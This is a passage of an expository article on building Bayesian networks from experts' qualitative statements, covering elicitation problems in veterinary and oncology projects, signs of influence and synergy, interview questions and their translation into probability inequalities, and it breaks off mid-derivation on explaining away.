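# Building a Bayesian network from an expert's qualitative statements

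## What a Bayesian network needs from an expert, and what an expert can say

A Bayesian network models several uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. It consists of a graph and a set of conditional probability tables. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second, and no path along the arrows may return to its starting node. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly into it. Each variable has a table that lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Engineers have built such networks, which older papers call belief networks, for medical diagnosis, fault finding, forensic science and accident investigation, mostly to infer unobservable quantities from observable ones.

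Where records are plentiful, a program can estimate a network's probability tables from them. Elsewhere an expert has to supply the numbers, and there may be thousands. Experts often cannot or will not give them, but they will readily say that a certain fault makes a failure more likely, or that two faults together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. Since about 1990, a small body of research has examined how much such statements can contribute to building a working network.

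### Graph, tables and joint distribution

Two causes and one effect are enough to show the problem. A blackout has two possible causes, a failed power station and a broken transmission line, and the two faults occur independently. The graph has an arrow from each fault to the blackout. The table for each fault holds a single number, the probability of that fault, and suppose that the utility's logs supply both. The table for the blackout holds four numbers, each of them the probability of a blackout in one situation:

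| | Line intact | Line broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Station running** | p(neither) | p(line) |
| **Station failed** | p(station) | p(both) |

None of the four probabilities is obviously 0 or 1. A grid may keep working after one fault, and a town may lose power because a transformer has blown, even when the station is running and the line is intact.

Together the three tables fix the probability of every possible state of affairs, by multiplication:

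Pr(station, line, blackout) = Pr(station) × Pr(line) × Pr(blackout | station, line)

In any Bayesian network, the joint distribution is likewise the product of every variable's probability given its parents. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2025) prove this in *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*. They order the variables so that parents come before their children, then use the chain rule of probability to write the joint distribution as a product in which each variable is conditioned on all those before it. The missing arrows allow them to drop from each factor every earlier variable that is not a parent.

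Their worked example has four yes/no variables. V1 and V2 are the parents of V3, and V3 is the only parent of V4. V1 is true with probability 0.25 and V2 with probability 0.5. V3 is true with probability 0.25 when only V1 is true and 0.2 when neither parent is, and V4 is true with probability 0.8 when V3 is. The probability that V2 is false and the other three are true is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.025. If V1 is false as well, the product is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.06. Adding the two gives 0.085, the probability that V2 is false and V3 and V4 are true, whatever the value of V1. Every other probability can be calculated with similar sums and divisions, though practical algorithms take shortcuts. The network needs eight numbers (one each for V1 and V2, four for V3 and two for V4), while listing the joint distribution directly would take fifteen.

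### How the count grows

The saving depends on variables having few parents. A yes/no variable with n yes/no parents needs 2^n probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. That is four for two parents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Parents with more than two values increase the total further, since the number of combinations is the product of the parents' numbers of values.

A network for diagnosing Classical Swine Fever, a viral disease of pigs, shows how many probabilities a network can need. It computes the probability that the virus is present from the signs a veterinarian sees on a farm. The early signs look much like those of ordinary airway and gut infections. In the Dutch epidemic of 1997 and 1998, the disease went undetected for an estimated six weeks, by which time 39 herds had it (Geenen and van der Gaag, *Developing a Bayesian Network for Clinical Diagnosis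 in Veterinary Medicine*). The network has 32 variables and over 1,100 probabilities, according to *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2012). An earlier version had 42 variables and over 2,400 probabilities.

In one table from that earlier version, a modelling decision raised the number of entries from 24 to 160. The variable "intra-uterine infection" had three values (no, early, late). Its parents were the presence of other infections, with four values, and the presence of the virus in the blood, with two, which made 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 entries. The variable only makes sense for sows, so to cover every pig Geenen and van der Gaag added a fourth value, "not applicable", and a third parent, the type of pig, with five values. That made 4 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 160 entries. These counts somewhat overstate the work. The entries for each combination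 of parent values must sum to one, so 8 of the original 24 follow from the rest, and most of the 160 only record that the variable is "not applicable" to pigs other than sows.

Some tables are large even though the network is small and its variables have few values. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) describes a network of 22 variables, none with more than three values, in which one variable requires 192 conditional probabilities. The paper reduces the 192 to seven by ignoring all but the simplest associations between variables. The noisy-or is a better-known simplification of this kind. It assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself, that each sometimes fails to, and that these failures are independent. A variable with n parents then needs n numbers.

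Such formulas save a lot of work, but an expert who uses one must accept its assumption about how causes combine. Under the noisy-or, two causes together never raise the probability of the effect by more than the sum of their separate contributions. An engineer who believes that the grid can survive either fault alone but not both together therefore cannot use the noisy-or.

### Why the numbers are hard to get

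The first place to look for a network's probabilities is data, but the available data are often inadequate. The Netherlands Cancer Institute wanted a network for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. The part describing the tumour alone had 40 variables and required about a thousand probabilities. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, report that the disease is too rare in the Netherlands for patient records to support reliable estimates, so the team kept the data for evaluating the finished network. Data can also be biased by how they were collected. For the swine fever system, practitioners and researchers collected cases from farms and from laboratory experiments, and Krak and van der Gaag, in *Knowledge-based Bias Correction*, explain that one cannot treat such a mixture as an unbiased sample from a single distribution.

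Published research has a different defect, in that it tends to report the wrong conditional probability. Medical papers often state how frequent a symptom is among people with a disease, but less often how frequent it is among people without it, and a network requires both. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, illustrate the mismatch with a small network for HIV infection. Its main table requires the probability of infection for each combination of needle sharing, sexual intercourse and condom use. Statistics on infected people instead give the share of them who had shared needles. That figure constrains the table but can't be entered in it directly.

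Renooij (2001), in *Probability elicitation for belief networks*, surveys the difficulties of getting probabilities from experts. People anchor on a first figure and adjust too little, overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, and are overconfident, especially near 0% and 100%. They also dislike putting numbers on their beliefs, because a number suggests more accuracy than they think they have. Some see the request as a test with a right answer and become less willing to cooperate.

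The oesophagus project ran into most of these problems. Its two oncologists had little experience of expressing their knowledge as numbers. They felt that a line marked 0, 0.5 and 1 gave them very little to go by, and they tended to space their marks on it to look neat. They could hardly imagine a hundred patients with a particular combination of characteristics, because they had never seen that many. Hypothetical bets took too long, and some described situations that the doctors found unethical.

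The team eventually got its numbers by replacing the mathematical notation with short descriptions of a patient and labelling the scale with words as well as percentages. The oncologists then gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, so at least some experts can fill in large tables. But van der Gaag and colleagues regarded these probabilities as rough first assessments, and the speed doesn't show whether another expert would have given similar ones.

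Researchers on the swine fever project tested that point. A Dutch expert had supplied every probability in the network. Between December 2006 and May 2007 the researchers put a few of the same questions to 38 pig experts in six other European countries. One was how likely a pig in the early stages of swine fever, with no other infection, is to show tear marks from inflamed eyes. The Dutch expert had put the probability at 0.29. The answers from abroad ranged from 0.15 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.58. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2010), in *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, also divided the probability scale into tenths. For each of the six probabilities they analysed, the most popular tenth contained between 27% and 47% of the answers, and the Dutch expert's answer fell outside it every time.

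The experts agreed much more on the order of the probabilities than on their values. Pigs whose upper airways are inflamed should snivel more often than pigs whose airways are not, and 28 of the 29 complete pairs of numerical answers respected this. The tear marks were a harder test, with four probabilities to rank according to which other infections the pig had. Here 18 of 29 series, or 62%, matched the order that van der Gaag and colleagues expected on veterinary grounds. Four different numbers in random order would match about one time in 24, so this is well above chance, but more than a third of the experts contradicted the expected order somewhere. The meetings were not controlled experiments, and a faulty translation may have led one country's experts to estimate the opposite of what the researchers had asked. The results suggest that experts who disagree widely about a probability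 can still largely agree about which of two probabilities is larger, most reliably when the comparison is simple.

### Three kinds of statement

Comparisons of this sort come in three standard forms, and the blackout serves for all of them.

A *qualitative influence* is a claim that a cause makes an effect more likely, marked with a plus sign, or less likely, marked with a minus sign. The engineer says that a failed station makes a blackout more likely, so this influence gets a plus sign. The claim must hold for every state of the effect's other parents, which here means both when the line is intact and when it is broken. Some real dependences fail this condition and have no single sign, such as the effect of a drug that helps patients with one form of a disease and harms those with another.

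An *additive synergy* is a claim about how the joint effect of two causes compares with the sum of their separate effects. If a failed station and a broken line together raise the probability of a blackout by more than the sum of the amounts by which each raises it alone, their synergy is positive. If they raise it by less, the synergy is negative. An engineer who thinks the grid can cope with one fault but not two is asserting a positive synergy. One who thinks either fault will nearly always black out the town is asserting a negative one, because the second fault can then raise the probability only slightly. In Druzdzel and van der Gaag's HIV example, condom use and intercourse have a negative additive synergy because the condom weakens the effect of intercourse on infection.

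A *product synergy* describes how, once the effect is known, learning about one cause changes the probability of another. Suppose the lights are out and a repair crew reports that the line is down. The engineer will usually think a failed station less likely, because the broken line already accounts for the blackout. The literature calls this pattern "explaining away" and gives it a minus sign. Before the blackout, the same report would not have changed the engineer's estimate for the station, because the two faults are independent until their shared effect is observed. The sign can also be plus. If the grid survives either fault but not both, and blackouts sometimes have other causes, then news of a broken line during a blackout makes a failed station more likely. The expert has to give a separate sign for each value of the effect, because a night with no blackout is also evidence about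 the two faults.

All three forms rely on an ordering of each variable's values, since "more likely" has to mean "more likely to be high". For a yes/no variable, the convention is to put yes above no. This choice is arbitrary, but if "line broken" is renamed "line intact" and yes stays above no, the influence on the blackout changes sign. Ordering the values takes more thought when a variable has several. The depth to which a tumour has invaded the wall of the oesophagus has a natural order, but the tumour's shape has no obvious one. A value such as "not applicable" in the swine fever network has no place on a scale from low to high.

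### Where the idea came from

Michael Wellman introduced these signs to study planning rather than to fill in tables. In an early conference paper, *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Wellman replaced each node's table with the direction of each parent's influence and asked what a planner could conclude from directions alone. The example was a patient who may have a disease, a test that carries some risk, and a treatment with side effects. Using only the signs, Wellman reduced the eight formally possible plans to three: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat only if the result is positive. Choosing among those three requires knowing how large the effects are. Wellman's 1990 article *Fundamental Concepts of Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* gave a fuller account, with additive synergy. Max Henrion and Marek Druzdzel then added another type of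 relation, product synergy, as Renooij notes in an overview, *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*.

In 1995 Druzdzel and van der Gaag proposed using the signs to elicit probabilities from experts. Their method accepts whatever an expert is willing to state, whether a sign, a range or an exact figure, and treats each statement as a constraint on the network's probabilities. They argued that experts make qualitative statements with conviction and little effort, and called the approach non-invasive. For the blackout, p(neither), p(station), p(line) and p(both) could each be anything from 0 to 1 at first, and each answer from the engineer rules out some combinations of the four.

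## Asking the expert: ordering values, choosing questions, recording answers

An answer from the engineer can rule out combinations of the four blackout probabilities only if the interviewer knows exactly what the engineer meant. Most of the interview procedure is there to make sure of this. The interviewer first agrees with the engineer on an order for each variable's values, then asks for the sign of each arrow while holding the other parents fixed. The interviewer next looks for circumstances in which the sign would reverse, and finally asks about pairs of causes.

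### Agreeing on which values are high

The values in the blackout example are quick to order, with "failed" above "running", "broken" above "intact", and "lights out" above "lights on". Van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen (2008), in *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts*, recommend the order that experts use when they reason about their field. In the swine fever network, they ordered each variable's values from the one found in a healthy pig up to the one that most suggests disease. An unfamiliar order is still mathematically valid, since the signs change to match it, but they expected it to confuse people during the interviews.

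The right order for a variable's values can depend on the effect being studied. One variable in the swine fever project recorded a pig's other infections: none, gut, airways, or both. "None" is lowest and "both" is highest. To study the tear marks that come with inflamed eyes, the researchers placed a gut infection below an airway infection. For diarrhoea the opposite order would presumably be right, so no single order works for both effects. The interviewer can instead replace the variable with two yes/no variables, one for each infection. These have the same four combinations, so the tables grow no larger, and each variable has an obvious order. The interviewer must then also ask whether the two infections tend to occur together.

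### Questions for the blackout

| Stage | Question to the engineer |
|---|---|
| Influence of the station | The line is intact. Is a blackout more likely if the station has failed than if it is running, less likely, or equally likely? And if the line is broken? |
| Influence of the line | The station is running. Is a blackout more likely if the line is broken than if it is intact, less likely, or equally likely? And if the station has failed? |
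| Reversal | Can you describe a night on which a broken line would make a blackout less likely? |
| Additive synergy | Picture 100 nights with the station running and 100 with the station down. Suppose the line breaks on all 200. In which group does that cause more extra blackouts? |
| Product synergy, blackout | The town is dark and you have no news of the station. A crew reports that the line is down. Does a failed station now seem more likely than before the report, less likely, or equally likely? |
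| Product synergy, no blackout | The lights are on and the same report comes in. What does it do to your estimate for the station? |
| Independence | You don't know whether the town has power. The same report comes in. Does it tell you anything about the station? |

The first two questions name the state of the other fault because an expert who isn't told the state will assume one. If we ask only whether a broken line makes a blackout more likely, the engineer will probably picture a running station, and the answer will apply to only half the table. Van der Gaag and colleagues suspected something similar in the swine fever interviews. They had trained their Dutch expert to treat anything a question left out as unknown, but thought the experts abroad may have assumed a default value.

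The reversal question is a quick way to find exceptions when a variable has too many parents for the expert to go through every combination, even if it seems redundant after only four comparisons. Suppose the town has a backup generator that usually starts when a broken line cuts the town off from the grid. If the station fails while the line is intact, the weakened grid may black out the town. If the line breaks as well, the generator usually takes over. A broken line therefore raises the probability of a blackout while the station is running and lowers it once the station has failed, so the interviewer should record two signs for the line, one for each state of the station. Feelders and van der Gaag (2005), in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences*, use such signs when estimating a network's probabilities from data.

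The additive synergy question is phrased in numbers of nights because an expert may think in multiples. Suppose the probability of a blackout is 0.02 with no fault, 0.04 with only the line broken, 0.30 with only the station failed and 0.60 with both. The engineer could truthfully say that a broken line doubles the risk whether or not the station has failed, and conclude that the faults have no synergy. But the broken line adds two blackouts per hundred nights when the station is working and thirty when it has failed, so the additive synergy is positive. This is probably the hardest question in the table, because it asks the engineer to compare two differences, which is difficult without numbers in mind.

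The interviewer records each answer as a plus, a minus, a zero or a question mark. In the definition that Druzdzel and van der Gaag use, a plus means only that higher values of the cause make high values of the effect at least as likely. An engineer can therefore give a plus even if they suspect that the effect disappears in some situations. A zero is a strong claim, because it makes the probabilities equal. "I don't know" is a question mark, which rules nothing out. Recording it as a zero would add a claim that the expert didn't make.

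Experts sometimes volunteer the size of an influence as well as its sign. The oncologists in the oesophagus project had to judge how deeply tumours invade the wall, on a scale from T1 to T4. They remarked that patients with ulcerating tumours shorter than five centimetres were 10% worse off than patients with polypoid (polyp-like) tumours of that length. Van der Gaag and colleagues called such remarks trends and encouraged them. After consulting the doctors, they took this one to mean that a tenth of the patients at each depth would be one level deeper if their tumour were ulcerating. For example, if the four depths have probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 for polypoid tumours, they become 0.18, 0.29, 0.39 and 0.14 for ulcerating ones. Tumour shape has no obvious order of its own, but the remark also gives it one with respect to depth.

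Preparing for an interview can take longer than the interview itself. The oesophagus team spent about ten hours writing patient descriptions before each two-hour interview, and held an interview every two weeks for two months. Experts need some preparation too. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) compares two formulas that fill in large tables from a few expert answers. Its four experts, two for each network, had a 20-minute introduction to graphs, probabilistic reasoning and what-if analysis, with a simple example. Experts would probably need a similar introduction before answering sign questions.

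### Answers to a different question

The most common problem is likely to be that the expert answers about frequency when asked about effect. If asked whether a broken line makes a blackout more likely, an expert may say "No, lines hardly ever break", which is about how often the cause occurs, or "No, the town usually keeps its power", which is about how often the effect follows. Neither answer is about the difference a broken line makes to the probability of a blackout. If a broken line raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.30, the town usually keeps its power, but the sign is still a plus.

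A statement that sounds causal can lead to the same confusion. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes a network built with three specialists in emergency medicine, each with more than ten years in the field. The engineers turned the specialists' statements into probabilities, showed them the draft network, and adjusted the tables by hand after their criticism. One statement was that a leg amputation "almost always causes severe hemorrhage". This puts the probability of severe hemorrhage after an amputation near 1 but doesn't give the probability without one, so an interviewer who wants the sign of the influence still has to ask.

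An expert may also answer in the reverse direction, from effect to cause, and Druzdzel and van der Gaag note that some experts are more confident in that direction. This does no harm when the expert gives only the sign of an influence, because the sign is the same in both directions. If a failed station makes a blackout more likely, a blackout makes a failed station more likely. The direction matters when the expert compares two causes. Suppose the station fails on one night in 1,000 and then causes a blackout with probability 0.8, while the line breaks on one night in 100 and then causes one with probability 0.3. Broken lines cause about three blackouts in 1,000 nights, and failed stations cause fewer than one. An engineer who says "it's usually the line" is right about the blackouts, but p(station), at 0.8, is still much larger than p(line), at 0.3.

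"The two together are worse than either alone" can be true even when the additive synergy is negative, so it does not establish a positive one. Suppose the probability of the outcome is 0.02 with no fault, 0.50 with a broken line, 0.60 with a failed station and 0.90 with both. Both faults together are worst, but the synergy is negative because the joint increase of 0.88 is less than the sum of the separate increases, 0.48 + 0.58 = 1.06.

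Answers about product synergy can mislead if the graph omits a dependence between the causes. Told that the line is down during a blackout, the engineer may say that a failed station now seems more likely, because a storm strong enough to bring down the line could have hit the station too. That reasoning is sound, but the network doesn't include the storm. The interviewer can detect this problem with the independence question at the foot of the table. If learning that the line is down changes the engineer's estimate for the station before anyone knows whether the town has power, the graph lacks an arrow or a common cause, and the interviewer should repair it before recording any synergy.

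### Asking fewer questions

A variable with n yes/no parents has only n influences, but checking each one against every state of the other parents takes n × 2^(n−1) comparisons. That is 4 for the blackout, 80 for five parents and 5,120 for ten, while the probability tables hold 4, 32 and 1,024 entries. With five or more parents, an expert who makes every comparison answers more questions than one who fills in the table, though the questions are easier. Signs therefore save work only when one answer covers many situations. Synergies add more questions. For example, five parents make ten pairs, and each pair has one additive synergy and, for a yes/no effect, two product synergies.

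Van der Gaag and Helsper (2004), in *Defining Classes of Influences for the Acquisition of Probability Constraints*, sorted influences into a small number of classes and built an efficient interview method on them. An early trial of a procedure from the same line of work was in neonatology, the care of newborn babies. An analysis of which qualitative features can occur together guided the interviewer.

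The blackout example shows why such an analysis can save questions. Four different probabilities have 24 possible orders. In eight of these each fault has a single sign, in eight only one fault does, and in eight neither does. Some answers also settle later questions. In the town with the backup generator, a broken line makes a blackout more likely while the station is running and less likely when it has failed. The additive synergy must then be negative, so the interviewer need not ask about it.

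An interviewer can also save questions by starting from a ready-made pattern. Network builders have long reused small fragments called idioms, which describe typical dependences among a few variables. In *Extending idioms for Bayesian network construction with qualitative constraints*, Onnes, Dastani and colleagues (2025) formally define idioms, including the signs and synergies that earlier descriptions left informal. An interviewer could show the engineer a two-cause pattern with explaining away already marked and ask whether it fits. But agreeing may take less thought than answering from scratch, so the reversal question would matter more here.

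### Checking "always" with case cards

Experts also offer signs without prompting. While supplying the swine fever network's structure and probabilities, the two Dutch specialists made remarks such as "observing skin haemorrhages always makes classical swine fever more likely". Van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen doubted that the specialists meant "always" in the mathematical sense. Experts draw such rules from the cases they have seen, while the mathematical property, monotonicity, has to hold for every possible combination of findings. The remark is also about how symptoms change the probability of disease, which no single table in the network gives, so the researchers had to compute it from the whole network.

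They took five signs of illness: abnormal faeces, an unsteady gait, fever, general malaise and skin haemorrhages. For each of the 32 combinations, they computed the probability that the virus was in the blood of an otherwise normal suckling piglet. They then compared each combination with every combination that added one more sign to it, 80 comparisons in all. The probability should never have fallen, but it did in four. All four involved adding abnormal faeces to a combination that already included unsteady gait and malaise, and the largest fall was from 0.017 to 0.014.

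The researchers put only these four comparisons to people. They made a card for each pig that listed its abnormal signs, assuming readers would take everything else to be normal. Two veterinarians, independent of the original specialists, looked at each pair of cards and picked the pig more likely to have the virus. Neither had to state or read a probability. Working separately, both confidently chose the pig with the additional sign, which agreed with the specialists' remark and showed that the network was wrong. Van der Gaag and colleagues reported using 4 comparisons instead of 80, but did not measure the time saved. They expected the full set to annoy experts who had already made the general claim.

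The method finds errors only where the network and the remark disagree. If the specialists were wrong about a sign and their probabilities reflected the same mistake, the network would pass and the veterinarians would not get a card. Nobody asked the veterinarians about the other 76 comparisons. Both said that diagnosis in infectious animal diseases is not monotone in general, and easily gave examples. One added that there was no point in testing more than six signs, since a pig with more would be dead.

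For experts who are not used to judging the likelihood of a single case, the 2008 paper suggests describing cases as frequencies, citing *Bringing order into bayesian-network construction* (Helsper, van der Gaag and colleagues, 2005). Frequencies may suit pig vets better than the oesophagus oncologists, who could not imagine a hundred similar patients. Larger networks are also harder to check. *Provisional propagation for verifying monotonicity of Bayesian networks* (Rietbergen, van der Gaag and Bodlaender, 2014) points out that violations of monotonicity can slip in despite careful engineering, and shows that checking for them generally takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Its tailored algorithm reduces that amount substantially.

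### What 38 pig experts agreed on

Feelders and van der Gaag state that experts' qualitative knowledge tends to be more robust than the numbers they give. Researchers tested this indirectly in the swine fever meetings abroad, by asking only for numbers and working out the order from them afterwards.

The meetings took place at veterinary institutes in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Poland. The 38 guests ranged from practising pig vets to researchers who run infection experiments. They heard a lecture on the network and saw a demonstration of the answering scale. Each question described a pig in a sentence and asked how likely a particular sign was. The scale beside it was a vertical line with the numbers 0, 15, 25, 50, 75, 85 and 100, and seven verbal labels from "(almost) impossible" through "fifty-fifty" to "(almost) certain".

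Van der Gaag and colleagues developed the scale during the oesophagus project, in four small studies. Participants listed the probability words they commonly used, ranked the seven most frequent, and judged how close each pair was in meaning. These judgements determined where each word went on the scale. In the fourth study, people made the same decisions whether they received probabilities as words or as numbers. The ranking of the words was stable from person to person, but their positions were less stable. For example, the oncologists took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, while the scale put it at 15%.

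The published analysis covers six of the twelve probabilities. Four are for tear marks in a pig that has early swine fever alone, with an airway infection, with a gut infection, or with both. Two are for snivelling, with and without inflamed upper airways. Most experts marked the line, and the researchers measured the positions of the marks, which gave 29 complete numerical series for tear marks and 29 for snivelling. Some experts circled words, which gave five complete verbal series for each sign.

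The average probability given for tear marks in a pig with no other infection ranged from 0.21 to 0.75 across countries. The country averages differed significantly for five of the six probabilities, all except snivelling in pigs with inflamed airways. But when the researchers compared the countries in pairs, every significant difference involved one country, labelled C. Much of the disagreement was within countries. In country F, for example, the answers for tear marks ranged from 0.15 to 0.79.

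Country C's experts said that swine fever does not exist there, which may have made the questions hard to answer. An audio recording led to the suspicion that a faulty translation had made them estimate the opposite of what was asked. If so, their estimates should fall as infections accumulate, but C's averages rise in the expected order: 0.21 with no other infection, 0.24 with a gut infection, 0.27 with an airway infection and 0.43 with both. Averages over five or six people can hide reversals, though, and C was one of the three countries where most of the violations occurred.

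The order of the experts' answers held up better than the numbers, and the verbal answers, which the researchers could rank but not measure, support this. For tear marks, the expected order held in 3 of 5 verbal sets and 18 of 29 numerical series. For snivelling, it held in all 5 verbal sets and 28 of 29 numerical series. In the one exception, an expert gave a probability of 0.40 for pigs with inflamed airways and 0.50 for pigs without.

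Chance can't explain the tear-mark result, even though ties make the test easier to pass than four different numbers would. The Dutch expert had used only two values, 0.29 and 0.66, each twice. Two low and two high answers placed at random would fit one time in six, or in only about five of the 29 series.

Even so, 11 experts broke the order. In seven series, the probability for a pig with no other infection was too high compared with one of the other probabilities. In the remaining four, the probability for a pig with both infections was lower than for a pig with only an airway infection. Each violation involves comparing a pig with one that has the same infections and at least one more. The sign of a qualitative influence describes this kind of comparison, so they matter for anyone collecting signs. None of the violations came from ranking gut against airway infections, where one might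 have expected disagreement.

Van der Gaag and colleagues explain the pattern by anchoring. Each expert probably based the first answer on how often they had seen such a pig, which varies a lot between people, and then adjusted it for each new question using knowledge of the disease. The questions covered no other infection, then an airway infection, then a gut infection, then both. In six of the 11 violations, the expert adjusted the answer in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Some experts rightly lowered their answer when moving from an airway to a gut infection, but went below their figure for no other infection. Others raised it for both infections, but not as far as their airway figure.

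The claim that order is more robust needs some care, because the study tested numbers and order differently. It compared experts' numbers with each other, but compared the order of each expert's answers with a ranking that the researchers had chosen. Two experts whose estimates differ by 0.5 throughout can both pass the order test. This is encouraging for someone who wants signs, but it doesn't show how well experts would do if asked for signs directly. They might do better, because ranking leaves no room for adjustments of the wrong size. They might also only seem to do better, because people tend to apply an intuitive rule, roughly "more of this means more of that", according to educational research cited in the 2008 paper. An expert who follows this rule will give consistent signs whether or not they are true.

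The researchers recommend agreeing on the order of related probabilities first, then asking for the numbers in that order, and supplying one reliable figure to start from if possible. If this had prevented the six violations caused by adjusting by the wrong amount, 24 of the 29 series would have kept the expected order, and five would still have broken it. A wrong sign will distort any number later estimated under it, so an interviewer should check the important signs with a second expert.

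## Turning each statement into inequalities

The interview produces a list of signs. We rewrite each sign as one or more inequalities between p(neither), p(station), p(line) and p(both) to see which values of these four numbers the engineer's answers rule out. This is mechanical once each kind of sign has an exact definition, but researchers needed several attempts to choose the definitions.

### Influences between yes/no variables

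A plus from the station to the blackout means that a failed station makes a blackout at least as likely as a running one, whatever the state of the line. This gives one inequality for each state:

p(station) ≥ p(neither)

p(both) ≥ p(line)

A minus sign reverses both inequalities, and a zero turns them into equalities. In general, a yes/no cause A has a positive influence on a yes/no effect B if Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | not A, x) for every combination x of values of B's other parents.

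*Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 1988) explains why it is not enough for an expert to say that A makes B more likely on average, although that would be easier. A sign that holds only on average can fail once someone learns the value of another of B's parents. In the town with the backup generator, a broken line makes a blackout more likely on average, but not on the rare night when the station has failed.

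### Effects with more than two values

Suppose the town's supply can have three values, ordered from low to high: full power, a brownout (reduced voltage) and a blackout. The table gives invented probabilities for three situations.

| | Full power | Brownout | Blackout | Brownout or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Line intact** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Line broken** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
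| **Line intact, cut-off switch fitted** | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A broken line makes the supply worse overall, even though it makes a brownout less likely. Positive influence is therefore defined by comparing the probabilities of "this value or higher". The probability of "brownout or worse" rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and that of "blackout" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the influence is positive. "Full power or worse" always has probability 1 and needs no comparison. One distribution *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as much probability to "this value or higher" for every value. A cause has a positive influence if, for any fixed values of the other parents, raising the cause's value always produces a distribution of the effect that dominates the previous one.

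The cut-off switch in the last row reacts to falling voltage. It restores full power in a third of the cases that would have been brownouts and disconnects the town in the rest. This makes "blackout" more likely and "brownout or worse" less likely, so the switch has no sign. Comparing average scores would give it a sign, but that sign would depend on the scale. If full power, brownout and blackout score 0, 1 and 2, the switch raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6. If they score 0, 4 and 5, it lowers the average from 1.7 to 1.5.

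Wellman rejected comparisons of means or medians. The values of many variables have an order but no natural scale, so a sign should not depend on how someone numbered them. One distribution dominates another exactly when its average is at least as high under every numbering that respects the order.

Wellman's second reason concerns chains of influences. If A makes B more likely, B makes C more likely, and A affects C only through B, we would like to conclude that A makes C more likely. Wellman (1987) showed in *Probabilistic Semantics for Qualitative Influences* that stochastic dominance allows this conclusion, and that it is the weakest definition to do so among those that compare the effect's distributions at different values of the cause and agree with the yes/no definition. Quadrant dependence, a weaker definition outside that class, also allows this conclusion, but it compares the distributions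 when the cause is *at most* some value. A planner chooses particular values, and Wellman showed that quadrant dependence cannot justify preferring one over another.

An expert who thinks about the most likely outcome can get the sign wrong. Suppose the probabilities of full power, brownout and blackout change from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. The second distribution dominates the first, but the most likely value drops from a blackout to a brownout. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* distinguishes monotonicity in dominance from monotonicity in the most likely value for whole networks, and shows that the first guarantees the second when the output has only two values. With three or more values, the interviewer should ask about "a brownout or worse" and "a blackout" separately.

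### How many inequalities a sign produces

Druzdzel and van der Gaag count one inequality for each pair of values of the cause, each value of the effect except the lowest, and each combination of the other parents' values. If the cause has k1 values, the effect has k0, and the other parents have K combinations, that makes

C(k1, 2) · (k0 − 1) · K

inequalities, where C(k1, 2) = k1(k1 − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. The station's influence on a yes/no blackout gives 1 · 1 · 2 = 2. In their HIV example, the influence of needle sharing on infection gives four, one for each combination of intercourse and condom use. They add eight conditions stating that every combination of parent values can occur, because they write everything in terms of the joint distribution, where a conditional probability is a fraction whose denominator must not be zero.

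Many of the inequalities are redundant when the cause has more than two values. If the distribution at value 2 dominates the one at value 1, and the distribution at value 3 dominates the one at value 2, then the one at value 3 also dominates the one at value 1. Only neighbouring values need to be compared, which leaves (k1 − 1) · (k0 − 1) · K inequalities. For a cause with five values, an effect with four and 16 combinations of other parents, the count falls from 480 to 192. For the same reason, the interviewer only needs to ask the expert to compare neighbouring values.

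### Additive synergy

The engineer's claim that the two faults do more together than the sum of what each does alone compares three increases over p(neither):

p(both) − p(neither) ≥ [p(station) − p(neither)] + [p(line) − p(neither)]

Adding 2 · p(neither) to both sides gives the usual form:

p(both) + p(neither) ≥ p(station) + p(line)

Another rearrangement gives p(both) − p(station) ≥ p(line) − p(neither). The left side is the increase a broken line causes when the station has failed, and the right side is the increase when the station is running. The interviewer asked for this comparison in the question about 100 nights with the station running and 100 with it down. The inequality is symmetric in the two faults, so the interviewer could equally ask how much a failed station adds with the line intact and with it broken.

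Renooij (1996), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks (the Binary Case)*, gives an example from baseball. A fielder makes an error with probability 0.05 in ordinary conditions, 0.2 if the batter has put spin on the ball, 0.3 if it is raining, and 0.7 if both are true. Since 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75 is more than 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, the synergy is positive.

If the effect has several values, the inequality must hold for the probability that the effect is at or above each value except the lowest. If the causes have several values, it must hold for every pair of values of one cause combined with every pair of values of the other. Druzdzel and van der Gaag's count is then C(k1, 2) · C(k2, 2) · (k0 − 1) · K, where k2 is the number of values of the second cause and K now counts only the combinations of values of the other parents. Comparing neighbouring values is again enough, because an increase over several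 steps is the sum of the increases over single steps. Two causes with five values each need 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons instead of 10 × 10 = 100, for each value of the effect above the lowest and each combination of values of the other parents.

### Product synergy, from explaining away

The third kind of statement is about beliefs after the effect is known, while the table holds probabilities of the effect given its causes. Bayes' rule connects the two.

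Let s be the probability that the station fails on a given night, independently of the line. Suppose that the town is dark and the line is broken. The odds of a failed station against a running one are then

s · p(both) : (1 − s) · p(line)

If the town is dark and the line is intact, the odds are

s · p(station) : (1 − s) · p(neither)

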